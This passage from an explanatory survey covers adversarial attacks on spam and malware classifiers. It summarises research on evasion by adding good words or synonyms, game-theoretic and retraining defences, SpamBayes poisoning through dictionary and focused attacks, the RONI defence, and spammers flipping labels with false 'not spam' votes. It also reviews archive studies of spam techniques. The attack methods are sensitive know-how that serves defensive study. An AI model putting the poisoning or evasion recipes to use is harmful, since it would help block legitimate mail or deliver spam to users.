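Predicting the spammer's best response is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues make it manageable by rounding scores to whole steps and building up the answer one feature at a time, which took about half a second per message in their slowest scenario. When every word takes the same effort to add, the spammer can add the strongest good words first and stop when the message passes.

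### Working backwards from the message

The replacement filter receives a message that may or may not be in its original form. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here *x′* is the message received, and *A(x)* is the version that the spammer would send in place of *x*. The filter uses this sum where naive Bayes would use the probability of *x′* in undisguised spam. The probability of *x′* in ham stays the same, because people who send ham don't disguise it.

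Suppose that the filter measures only the four words in the example, and that each good word appears in 8% of ham and 1% of spam. A message arrives that contains all four. Ordinary naive Bayes puts the odds of spam at about 1.6:1 and delivers the message. But the spammer would have added any missing good words to spam that contained both incriminating words, so 100% of such spam contains both good words. Each good word's ratio therefore changes from 1:8 to 100:8, or 12.5:1. The odds become 100 × 12.5 × 12.5, or 15,625:1, and the filter blocks the message.

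The good words now count as evidence of spam, but only in a message that would have needed them to get past the filter. They still count in favour of a message without incriminating words, because a spammer would have had no reason to add them. This is an advantage over forbidding negative weights, which prevents any word from counting in a message's favour.

With a real vocabulary, there are far too many possible originals to check them all. Dalvi and colleagues prove results that narrow the search, and in practice they count only the disguised originals that differ from the received message in a single feature. This gives a lower bound on the sum. In the example, the odds are then about 311:1, still more than enough to block the message.

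A spammer who followed the model would never send a message containing both incriminating words and neither good word. The formula's sum for such a message is therefore zero, and the filter delivers it, so a careless spammer who sends undisguised spam could get through where a careful one would not. For the same reason, the filter delivers some legitimate messages that ordinary naive Bayes would block.

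### Three ways of disguising spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on two email collections. One was the linguists' mailing list that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, which included 481 spam messages. The other had 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate messages about conferences or jobs. They divided each collection into ten parts and tested the filters on each part after training them on the other nine.

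The simulated spammer could disguise messages in three ways. In the first scenario, each added word reduced the spammer's gain of 20 by 1 point, which limited it to about 20 words. In the second, each added character reduced the gain by 0.1, which allowed about 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and lost 1 point for each replacement. The table gives the results for the linguists' list with a penalty of 10 for blocking ham.

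| Disguise | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Ham blocked by naive Bayes | Spam missed by replacement filter | Ham blocked by replacement filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past ordinary naive Bayes. The replacement filter missed 93 spam messages, nearly the same number that naive Bayes missed before the attack. Those earlier messages got through undisguised, so predicting disguises does little to catch them. When the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was raised to 1,000, the replacement filter blocked none in any scenario, but it missed more spam: 164 messages when spammers added words and 229 when they substituted synonyms.

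Swapping in synonyms got spam past the replacement filter more often than adding words did, possibly because replacing a word removes evidence instead of outweighing it. The simulated spammer was limited to the synonyms in WordNet. A person, or a program that rewrites whole sentences, would have more options.

These results measure how well the replacement filter does against a spammer who behaves exactly as its builders predicted. The simulated spammer used the costs the builders had assumed and planned every disguise against the old filter. The published figures also omit the replacement filter's performance on undisguised spam, where the formula is weakest.

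### Allowing for uncertainty about the spammer

Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that neither side is likely to know the other's values in practice, but think that each could make a rough guess. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, build the uncertainty into the filter. Its builders specify a range for each unknown, such as a cost of 0.4 to 0.6 points per added word. A program then draws 1,000 imaginary spammers from these ranges and works out the best attack for each. The share of them who would turn *x* into *x′* becomes a weight in the sum:

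$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_x p(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Dalvi and colleagues' filter is the special case in which every weight is either 0 or 1.

Naveiro and colleagues tested a faster version, which samples the possible original messages, against a spammer who could add up to two words. They averaged their figures over 100 random splits of each collection into training and test mail.

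| Collection | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Ham blocked, naive Bayes | Spam missed, uncertain-spammer filter | Ham blocked, uncertain-spammer filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 60.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| Enron | 100% | 28.3% | 30.5% | 13.2% |
| Linguists' list | 100% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 3.9% |

The new filter did better on every measure, but it still blocked 13.2% of the legitimate mail in the Enron collection, which is more than any email provider could accept. This is partly due to the underlying naive Bayes model, which had blocked more than twice as much.

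A separate test with one added word varied the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. The filter with fixed assumptions lost accuracy as that estimate moved away from the one its builders had assumed. The filter with ranges stayed above 87% accuracy throughout, but wide ranges made it less accurate when the spammer behaved as expected.

The method also requires a lot of computation when the spammer can add many words. If a received message contains 40 of the words that the filter measures, and the spammer could have added up to two of them, there are 821 possible originals. If the spammer could have added up to 20, there are about 619 billion. Sampling helps, but the experiments tested at most two added words, while the attacks that Lowd and Meek measured used between nine and several hundred.

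### Equilibrium and the order of moves

The other large simplification in the original game is that it ends after one round. A spammer whose disguise stops working will look for another, and the filter's builders will have to respond again. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, here a filter and a way of writing spam, where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The arms race would stop there, though a lot of spam might still get through.

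Dalvi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if every possible change to a message either loses the spammer exactly 1 point or is impossible. Finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which nobody has. The general problem is much harder because there are so many possible strategies. Ten words that can each be present or absent make 1,024 messages, and a filter can pass or block each of them, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible filters.

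In a repeated version of the game on the linguists' list, the spammer learned a fresh naive Bayes model of the current filter in each round. Each time the filter was retrained, the good words that the spammer had just used stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them. Those words then became rare in spam again, and a round later they were once more useful to the spammer. The filter's score kept alternating between two levels, but it stayed well above that of ordinary naive Bayes in every round. A filter trained on several rounds of mail might damp this cycle, because the words would not look innocent again so quickly.

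*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) focuses on the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. In this version, the spammer moves first by changing the spam, and the filter's operator then retunes the filter.

They illustrate the idea with a detector for computers that malware has turned into spam senders. The detector flags any machine that sends more than a set number of emails a day. The attacker responds by sending fewer, but would earn almost nothing by sending almost none. The operator responds by lowering the limit, but a very low limit would flag ordinary users. At equilibrium, the attacker sends as many emails as the limit allows, and the operator can't lower the limit further without raising too many false alarms.

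An operator can use such a prediction to judge a new feature before paying for it. In simulations by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, some features that separated the classes well at first were of little use once the adversary had adapted. If the predicted equilibrium is unsatisfactory, they recommend changing the game, either by measuring something new or by making existing features harder to fake. Their game, like the original, assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs.

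Other researchers have the filter's builders move first, choosing the filter that will perform best after spammers have studied it and responded. This order suits a filter already in service, which spammers can probe with test messages. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, credit Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer with a game of this kind in 2011. The game's solution requires features that can take any numerical value, so it does not fit a filter that records only whether each word is present. The solution also strictly limits the form of the attacker's costs.

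Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) use the same order of moves in *Strategic Classification*, which also covers people, such as job applicants, who change their own attributes to get a favourable decision. They give efficient, nearly optimal methods for when the cost of a change is roughly the difference between one score for the new version and another for the original. They also prove that, for general cost functions, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard.

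### Replacing one word with another

All these games depend on a realistic measure of how much effort a change takes. Lowd and Meek's simplest version counts every word the spammer adds or removes. Changing "money" to "cash" then counts as two changes, although it takes no effort and leaves the offer intact. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik group features that can do the same job, such as synonyms or different spellings of a word, and don't count swaps within a group. By this measure, attacks on filters trained on the Enron mail took much less effort, and the reduction grew with the size of the groups.

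Substitution also undermines feature selection, the common practice of measuring only the most informative words. If a filter measures "money" but not "cash", a spammer who swaps the first for the second removes evidence without adding any that the filter can detect. Li and Vorobeychik tested this with naive Bayes, a neural network and two support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes), using between 5 and 1,000 words from the Enron mail. The number of words needed to reach the lowest error rate was generally higher with an attacker than without one. Feature selection normally helps keep a classifier from learning accidental patterns in its training data, so builders have to weigh that benefit against the ways it helps spammers evade the filter.

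Their simpler remedy replaces each group of substitutes with a single feature recording whether the message contains any member of the group, so the spammer gains nothing by swapping one for another. This often beat Brückner and Scheffer's method on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on the linguists' list. It also requires someone to think of the substitutes in advance.

The more elaborate remedy is a game in which the filter moves first. It chooses the word weights *w* to minimise the errors on ham as it stands and on spam as the spammer would rewrite it:

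$$\min_w\ \sum_{\text{ham}}\ell\bigl(f_w(x),\text{ham}\bigr)+\sum_{\text{spam}}\ell\bigl(f_w(O(w,x)),\text{spam}\bigr)$$

Here *f<sub>w</sub>(x)* is the filter's score for message *x*, *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong or doubtful score, and *O(w,x)* is the spammer's rewritten version. The full formula also penalizes large weights and lets the builders set the relative importance of the two kinds of error. Training is difficult because every change to the weights changes how the spammer would rewrite the messages. Li and Vorobeychik made the problem manageable by grouping the training spam into 100 clusters and adding the spammer's possible responses a few at a time.

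Li and Vorobeychik tested this filter on three collections, two of email and one of web advertisements. On all three, it made fewer errors under attack than Brückner and Scheffer's method and an ordinary support vector machine. When the attacker could send more test messages, the filter spread its weight over more words. However, the calculation is slow. Li and Vorobeychik later wrote that it can handle only dozens of features, whereas Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters had almost 290,000.

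### Retraining on predicted disguises

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, replace the large calculation with a loop. They train a filter, compute the disguise for each spam message that best evades the filter, add the disguised versions to the training data as spam, and train again. The loop ends when it produces no new disguises, which usually took 5 to 20 rounds. This form of adversarial training works with any learning algorithm.

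When the loop stops, the training data contain the best disguise of every spam message against the final filter. The filter's total training error includes its errors on these disguises, on the original messages and on the disguises from earlier rounds, so it is at least as large as the error a spammer could cause with the training messages. This guarantee fails if real spammers find better disguises than the program does, or if the builders later remove some of the added examples to restore the original balance of spam and ham.

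With 30 words, the loop did nearly as well as the full calculation and ran much faster. With 2,000 words from the Enron mail, the retrained filters kept high accuracy whether the spammer faced a small or large penalty for changing a message, while the ordinary filters did badly when the penalty was small. Li and colleagues used images of handwritten digits instead of email to test whether retraining harms accuracy when nobody is evading. The retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones. Lowd and Meek had retrained their filters once, on attacks that had already happened, whereas the loop runs many rounds of attack and retraining before the filter is used against real spammers.

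Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a filter's builders misjudge the penalty a spammer incurs for altering a message. They trained a filter on the assumption that this penalty rises exponentially as a message moves away from its original form, and attacked it with a spammer whose penalty rose with the square of the distance. They then tried a spammer who could swap equivalent words with little penalty. The defence held up in both cases. Together with Naveiro and colleagues' results, this suggests that a wrong guess about the penalty may do less harm than a wrong guess about the spammer's expectations. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups tested different kinds of filter and neither used real spammers.

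Li and colleagues had data from an earlier experiment in which people tried to rewrite ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. These rewrites did far less damage than the computed attacks, and retraining on a model of the participants' behaviour made the filter more robust. Li and colleagues conclude that computed attacks probably overstate the danger in many settings. However, the experiment used only ten emails, and professional spammers have more to gain than volunteers and can also use software.

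### Features that an attacker has to keep

When a program predicts how an attacker will disguise a message, it produces a list of changed features, and some lists do not match anything the attacker could use. For example, the program might get spam past the filter by deleting every word that describes the offer, which would make the message useless to the spammer. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, measured how much this matters for detectors of malicious PDF files. This is easier to test with malware than with spam, because a researcher can open an altered file in a protected environment and see whether it still does harm.

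In the test, a program attacked each detector by altering 100 malicious files while keeping them harmful, and the result was the number of files that failed to get through. The test was then repeated on detectors retrained either on abstract changes to features or on working files from the same attack program.

| Detector | Attacks stopped, original | Attacks stopped, after training on abstract changes | Attacks stopped, after training on working files |
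|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate (content and metadata) | 2% | 100% | 96% |

Training on abstract changes protected the detector that measured content and metadata well enough, but left a large gap in the defences of the two that measured structure. It also made the detectors noticeably worse at catching ordinary malware at very low false positive rates, which are the rates users need.

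Tong and colleagues narrow the gap with conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the attack. When they computed disguises that left these features unchanged, training on abstract changes became effective for the structural detectors too. Statistical methods could not identify the features. Malicious files often lack an author's name, for example, but only because attackers don't bother to add one, and they easily could. Some conserved features are also common in harmless files, so they are weak evidence that a file is malicious. They are useful because they rule out disguises that would not work.

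The closest equivalent in spam is the link, address or phone number that most spam has to include. Legitimate newsletters need one too, so its presence alone doesn't identify spam. But requiring the predicted spam used in training to include one could avoid training the filter on messages that no spammer would profit from sending.

Tong and colleagues also tested the retrained detectors against other kinds of attack. Detectors trained on working files from one attack program were fragile against different methods. Those trained on abstract changes that left the conserved features fixed held up well against all of them, including attacks that altered the supposedly conserved features.

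## Corrupting the mail a filter learns from

Retraining works best when the new mail is a fair sample of what people send. Spammers write much of that mail, so they can choose some of the examples that the filter learns from. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks that do this to make SpamBayes, the filter that Wittel and Wu had tested with padded spam, block legitimate mail.

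Spammers can profit from this indirectly. People who keep losing real messages may turn the filter off, or search the spam folder and see the advertisements there. A company bidding for a contract could also use such an attack to keep a rival's bid from reaching the customer.

### How SpamBayes learns a word's score

SpamBayes counts how many spam and ham messages in its training mail contain each token. Let *N<sub>S</sub>* and *N<sub>H</sub>* be the total numbers of spam and ham messages, and *N<sub>S</sub>(w)* and *N<sub>H</sub>(w)* the numbers that contain token *w*. The token's raw score is

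$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

This is 0 for a token that has appeared only in ham and 1 for a token that has appeared only in spam. A token seen once or twice would get an extreme score on very little evidence, so the filter blends the raw score with a starting value *x*:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here *N(w)* is the number of training messages that contain the token, and *s* sets how much evidence it takes to move the score away from *x*.

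From each new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the token scores into a message score between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. By default, it labels a message ham if the score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, with *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. The word "quorum" appears in 20 of the ham messages and none of the spam, so its score is 0.02. A spammer then sends 101 messages that contain "quorum" among thousands of other words, and the recipient marks them all as spam. After retraining, the word's score is 0.83. A more common word in the same messages, originally found in 2,000 ham and 500 spam messages, moves only from 0.20 to 0.23.

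Rare words are therefore the easiest to corrupt, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate message, so the attacker includes as many words as possible. Adding one word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other.

The recipient has made no mistake, because the attack messages really are spam. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a 2004 message to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Pitt expected a similar effect even if nobody planned it. He wrote that once enough spammers padded their messages with common words, continued training would make those words neutral or even spammy.

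### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker's messages reach the training data and that the user always labels them as spam. The attacker can write any text in the body but has little control over the headers. For the main test, they drew 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the mail of the energy company Enron. They repeated each test ten times, holding out different messages each time to measure the damage.

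In the dictionary attack, every attack message contains an entire word list. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings in real messages. Nelson and colleagues also simulated a message containing every possible token, which nobody could send, and the filter soon labelled all ham as spam.

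They conclude that controlling 1% of the training messages makes the filter unusable. That seems fair for a user who finds a third of their mail in the wrong folders, but the percentage counts messages, not words. The 204 messages in the Usenet version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail.

In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. An attacker could respond by splitting the word list across several messages, but at 5,000 words each, the 101 Usenet messages would become 1,818, increasing their share of the training mail from 1% to about 15%. The attacker could also use a shorter list. In a later run by the same researchers, the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words caused the filter to misclassify 19% of ham, slightly more than the full dictionary did.

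Message length may also explain why Lowd and Meek found retraining so effective. Their simulated spammers added at most 100 words to each message, so retraining on that spam corrupted far fewer words.

### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular email can use a focused attack, sending spam that contains only the words the attacker expects to find in that email, not a whole dictionary. To block a rival's bid, these might be the names of the rival company, its products and its staff.

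To test this, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and started from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated the attacker's knowledge by including each word of the target in the attack messages with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Fewer messages weakened the attack. With 100, each containing about half of the target's words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

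An attack can work with partial knowledge because each attack message raises the scores of the words it includes much more than it lowers the scores of the words it leaves out. The omitted words' scores fall slightly because each message adds to the total number of spam messages.

Whether the attack keeps the target email out of the inbox also depends on the mail program, because some programs move "unsure" messages to a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. In a later test by the same researchers, an attacker who knew half of the target's words and controlled 1% of the training mail got 23% of targets labelled spam and 71% labelled unsure. A program that leaves unsure mail in the inbox would still have shown the recipient most of those emails.

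### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures what a message would do to the filter before letting the filter learn from it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from mail that the filter already has, and train a small filter on them.
2. Train a second filter on the same 20 messages plus the new one.
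3. Run both filters on another 50 messages whose labels are known, and count how many more mistakes the second filter makes.
4. Repeat this with five different samples, average the results, and discard the new message if it does substantial harm.

The samples are small so that a single message has a visible effect. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by an average of at least 6.8 out of about 25. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

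In a later, larger test by the same researchers, the defence still caught every dictionary message, but it also discarded about 3% of harmless training mail. With no attack under way, using the defence lowered the share of ham that the filter classified correctly from about 97% to 95% and raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%. Training took about a hundred times as long in their unoptimised program. The researchers also warned that the defence might discard the first examples of a new kind of spam, because these can look unlike any earlier spam and the filter may do worse after learning from them. The filter would then take longer to learn to recognise new spam, which is the purpose of retraining.

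RONI is much less effective against the focused attack, because the target email hasn't arrived yet and the test messages may share few words with it. The table shows the share of target emails that SpamBayes still labelled ham in the later test, where the attacker controlled 1% of the training mail.

| Target's words known to the attacker | Labelled ham, no defence | Labelled ham, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
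| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

The defence helped most when the attacker knew most of the words, probably because longer lists overlap more with other people's messages. Even then, the filter failed to label about four out of five target messages as ham.

### Moving the thresholds

The other defence keeps the poisoned mail in the training data and adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so a message that scores 0.9 after the attack may be legitimate. If spam still scores higher than ham, new thresholds could separate them.

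To find these thresholds, the operator trains the filter on half of the training mail and scores the other half. For any possible threshold *t*, the operator then computes

$$g(t)=\frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t)+N_{H,>}(t)}$$

where *N<sub>S,<</sub>(t)* is the number of spam messages that score below *t* and *N<sub>H,></sub>(t)* is the number of ham messages that score above it. At a low threshold, little spam scores below *t* and much ham scores above it, so *g* is close to 0. At a high threshold, it is close to 1. One version of the defence puts the boundary between ham and unsure where *g* is 0.05, and the boundary between unsure and spam where it is 0.95. Another uses 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower band for unsure messages.

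Under the dictionary attack, this defence stopped the filter from labelling any ham as spam, and only a moderate share of ham became unsure. But almost all spam became unsure too, even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail. Nelson and colleagues conclude that both defences were successful, which overstates how well this one worked. Users would keep their legitimate mail but would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand, so the spammer would get much the same result as if they had switched the filter off.

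### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

Two years before these experiments, Graham-Cumming had examined an argument among filter makers about whether "Bayesian poisoning" existed, and remarked that people's opinions seemed to depend on what they were selling. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said innocent words could defeat Bayesian filters. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said such tricks had little if any success. Paul Graham argued that spammers could not know which words were innocent for each recipient.

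The two sides were also using one name for two kinds of attack. Graham-Cumming separated attacks that get spam delivered, such as adding good words, from attacks that turn innocent words into evidence of spam and so cause false positives. He cited one published experiment on the second kind, from 2004, in which Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so in the worse case a third of the messages the filter flagged were legitimate.

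Graham-Cumming then tried a poisoning attack of his own, this time to get spam through. He sent spam messages to a filter that trained automatically on its own classifications. Each message contained a single random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE", under the headers of a real spam message. These messages added to the spam total without containing any of the usual spam words, so those words came to look rarer in spam and the filter gave them less weight. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

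About a hundred messages did serious damage in the dictionary attack, which weakens the "impractical" half of that verdict but doesn't show that spammers were using such attacks. Replying to Nelson and colleagues' results in April 2008, Mason wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use them in the four years since the 2004 report, though he still thought RONI might be worth adding to SpamBayes. Spammers may have lacked a motive, because whoever sends the dictionary messages does all the work, while every spammer who writes to the same recipient benefits if the filter is turned off.

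### False reports from users

Large webmail providers let users report spam that reached the inbox and move legitimate mail out of the spam folder. An attacker can use this feedback to get spam labelled as ham, which Nelson and colleagues had ruled out. *SAGE* (2026) calls this label flipping and contrasts it with clean-label attacks, which leave correct labels in place. The dictionary attack is closer to a clean-label attack, because the user correctly labels its messages as spam. Flipped labels are easier for an inspector to spot, but they can do a lot of harm if nobody checks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes research in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced a filter's accuracy.

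Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of user votes at a large webmail provider in *Spam or ham?* (2011). They found that spammers controlled many hijacked accounts through bots and used them both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the sending machines stay in use for longer. The researchers clustered the accounts and identified 1.1 million that spammers might have taken over, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They report that this was nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods then used to find hijacked accounts that sent spam.

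Gmail has faced the same tactic. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew its filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how much spam got through as a result.

Bursztein recommends three precautions. The provider should limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses, for example by giving each further report from the same user less weight. Before switching to a new filter, it should run the old and new filters on the same mail and investigate large differences. It should also keep a fixed set of carefully checked messages, both attacks and normal mail, that every new filter must classify correctly before release. Limiting each user's influence drives spammers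 to acquire more accounts. The checked set can miss damage to any kind of mail it doesn't contain, much as RONI misses the focused attack.

People also file false reports against legitimate senders and content. Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, which is close to the rival-bid scenario that Nelson and colleagues imagined. He advises providers to check that reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before penalising anyone. There is a related risk when software supplies the labels. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a September 2026 study of malware detectors that learn from antivirus verdicts, the researchers poisoned the training data to change the verdicts on chosen files, both harmful and harmless.

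User reports remain central to Gmail. Google's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* describes the system as machine learning powered by user feedback. Google's account of the 2024 holiday season, *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that a new large language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Reviewing more reports could help Google catch false spam reports against legitimate senders, but catching false "not spam" votes takes a separate check.

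## What archives of spam show about the arms race

Most of the experiments so far used simulated spammers, which behaved as the researchers' models predicted. Researchers can use archives of real spam to test those models' assumption that spammers drop a technique once filters catch it. Pu and Webb (2006) did this in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, using about 39,000 messages a month over roughly three years from SpamArchive, a public collection.

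### Dating a technique with a filter's tests

To find out which tricks each message used, Pu and Webb ran the messages through SpamAssassin, a free filter built largely from handwritten tests. Each test looks for one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or an invalid date, and adds to the message's score if it finds it. The filter normally flags a message that reaches 5 points. Pu and Webb used the individual test results rather than this verdict, working out what share of each month's spam triggered each test. This gave them a curve showing each technique's popularity over time.

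Pu and Webb sorted 495 tests by the shape of these curves. In 236 cases (48%), the technique went "extinct", falling to zero or close to it. Another 64 (13%) "co-existed" with the filter, staying in use to the end of the period. The remaining 195 fluctuated too much to classify or mixed several patterns. Disguising words with HTML, the code that lays out web pages and many emails, became popular in 2003 and then slowly declined. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters learning to detect it. They thought the survival of illegal characters in subject lines, despite detection, might depend on some other condition in the spammers' environment.

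*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, collected by a personal mail server and a server for about 3,000 school users. About half the techniques went extinct and 31% co-existed. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting rule, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which very readily classifies techniques as extinct. Unless a curve fluctuates a lot, a test that matches nothing in the final month counts as extinct, however common the technique was before, and so does a test that never matched anything. The collection averaged about 3,400 messages a month, so a technique used in one message in 3,400 would be missing from the final month more than a third of the time by chance.

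Irwin and Friedman suggest that every test eventually stops matching spam because spammers alter the technique it detects. If so, spammers haven't always abandoned a trick when its test stops matching. They may, for example, still be misspelling "Viagra", but in a new way.

### Old filters and new spam

Pu and Webb used one version of SpamAssassin, from 2005, so their curves didn't show when filters had begun to look for each technique. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues added that history by running six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages from Bruce Guenter's Spam Archive. Guenter had collected these since 1998 with spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers turned off the tests that consult blacklists because they could not get old copies of all the lists.

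They first counted how often each year's spam triggered the tests introduced in each release. The count peaked around the year of the release and then fell. The 2009 release was the exception, probably because spammers had had little time to react. They then checked which release's full set of tests matched each message best. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

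Grouping the messages by which releases caught them gives an idea of how long each side takes to react.

| Kind of spam | Share of archive | 2002 release | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Prevalent from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
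| Mostly before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

The kind of spam that became dominant around 2004 largely evaded SpamAssassin's 2005 release, and the filter caught it reliably only from January 2007. The kind that began to grow in 2007 got through until mid-2009. SpamAssassin was therefore two or three years behind. Calais Guerra and colleagues infer that the developers wrote tests for a kind of spam only once it made up at least 10% of the total. The catch rates understate what SpamAssassin could do in practice, since a working installation would also have used blacklists.

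Many spammers were even slower. The kind of spam that the 2007 release caught almost perfectly still made up nearly half of all spam three years later. In 2010, the newest release was the best match for only 60% of messages, and an older release was a better match for the rest. Some of these senders may have been using old bulk-mail software or believed that the old tricks still worked.

Most game-theoretic models in which a filter's builders predict the spammer's response assume a single opponent who adapts. Calais Guerra and colleagues instead describe many opponents at different stages. They warn that a filter tuned only to the latest tricks may let old ones back in, and suggest combining old and new filters. Their archive contains no legitimate mail, so it can't show how many legitimate messages the old filters would block.

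### Why a technique disappears

Calais Guerra and colleagues read the decline after each release as evidence that spammers notice when filters detect their tactics. But developers write a test when a technique is common, and many techniques would decline from a peak anyway. Tests based on the spam of 2006 should fit that year's spam best even if no spammer reacts to them. A better comparison would be with equally common techniques that no filter tested for. If those declined just as fast, the filters would not be the explanation.

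The timing also does not always fit Pu and Webb's explanation. HTML disguises began to decline at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin's tests for them first appeared in its June 2004 release, so that release cannot have started the decline. Calais Guerra and colleagues regard this timing as confirming the explanation, which could still be right because other filters may have caught the trick earlier.

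Changes in how an archive collects spam can look like changes in spammers' behaviour. Calais Guerra and colleagues thought that spammers quickly abandoned peculiarities of the 2006 spam when the January 2007 release came out. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, traced a 2006 spike in the same archive to a single spam trap that was later switched off. Some of the peculiar spam may have vanished from the archive because the trap closed, while spammers went on sending it elsewhere.

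Techniques can also spread for reasons that have little to do with text filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues list ten that became more common after SpamAssassin began testing for them. Five involve the greeting a sending computer uses to identify itself to the receiving mail server. One of these, a greeting containing a numerical address, rose from 2% of spam to 9%, probably as a by-product of spammers moving to networks of hijacked computers during these years. By contrast, spammers can easily fix invalid Outlook message IDs, which fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals, which fell from 13% to 1%.

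One test suggests that spammers largely ignored SpamAssassin. In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), Justin Mason follows a test for an unusual format in the marker that separates the parts of an email. It matched 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. Anyone could read the test in the project's public code from May 2004, but it stayed about as effective over the next four months. Its effectiveness fell a little more after the official release in September, but it was still catching a good portion of spam the following May. Mason guessed that many spammers used pirated software that they couldn't update, and that others cared more about getting past the filters of big providers such as AOL.

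Even with a single campaign, such as one from 2026 that stopped using its own trick, outsiders can usually see what changed more easily than why.

### How Twitter spammers looked legitimate

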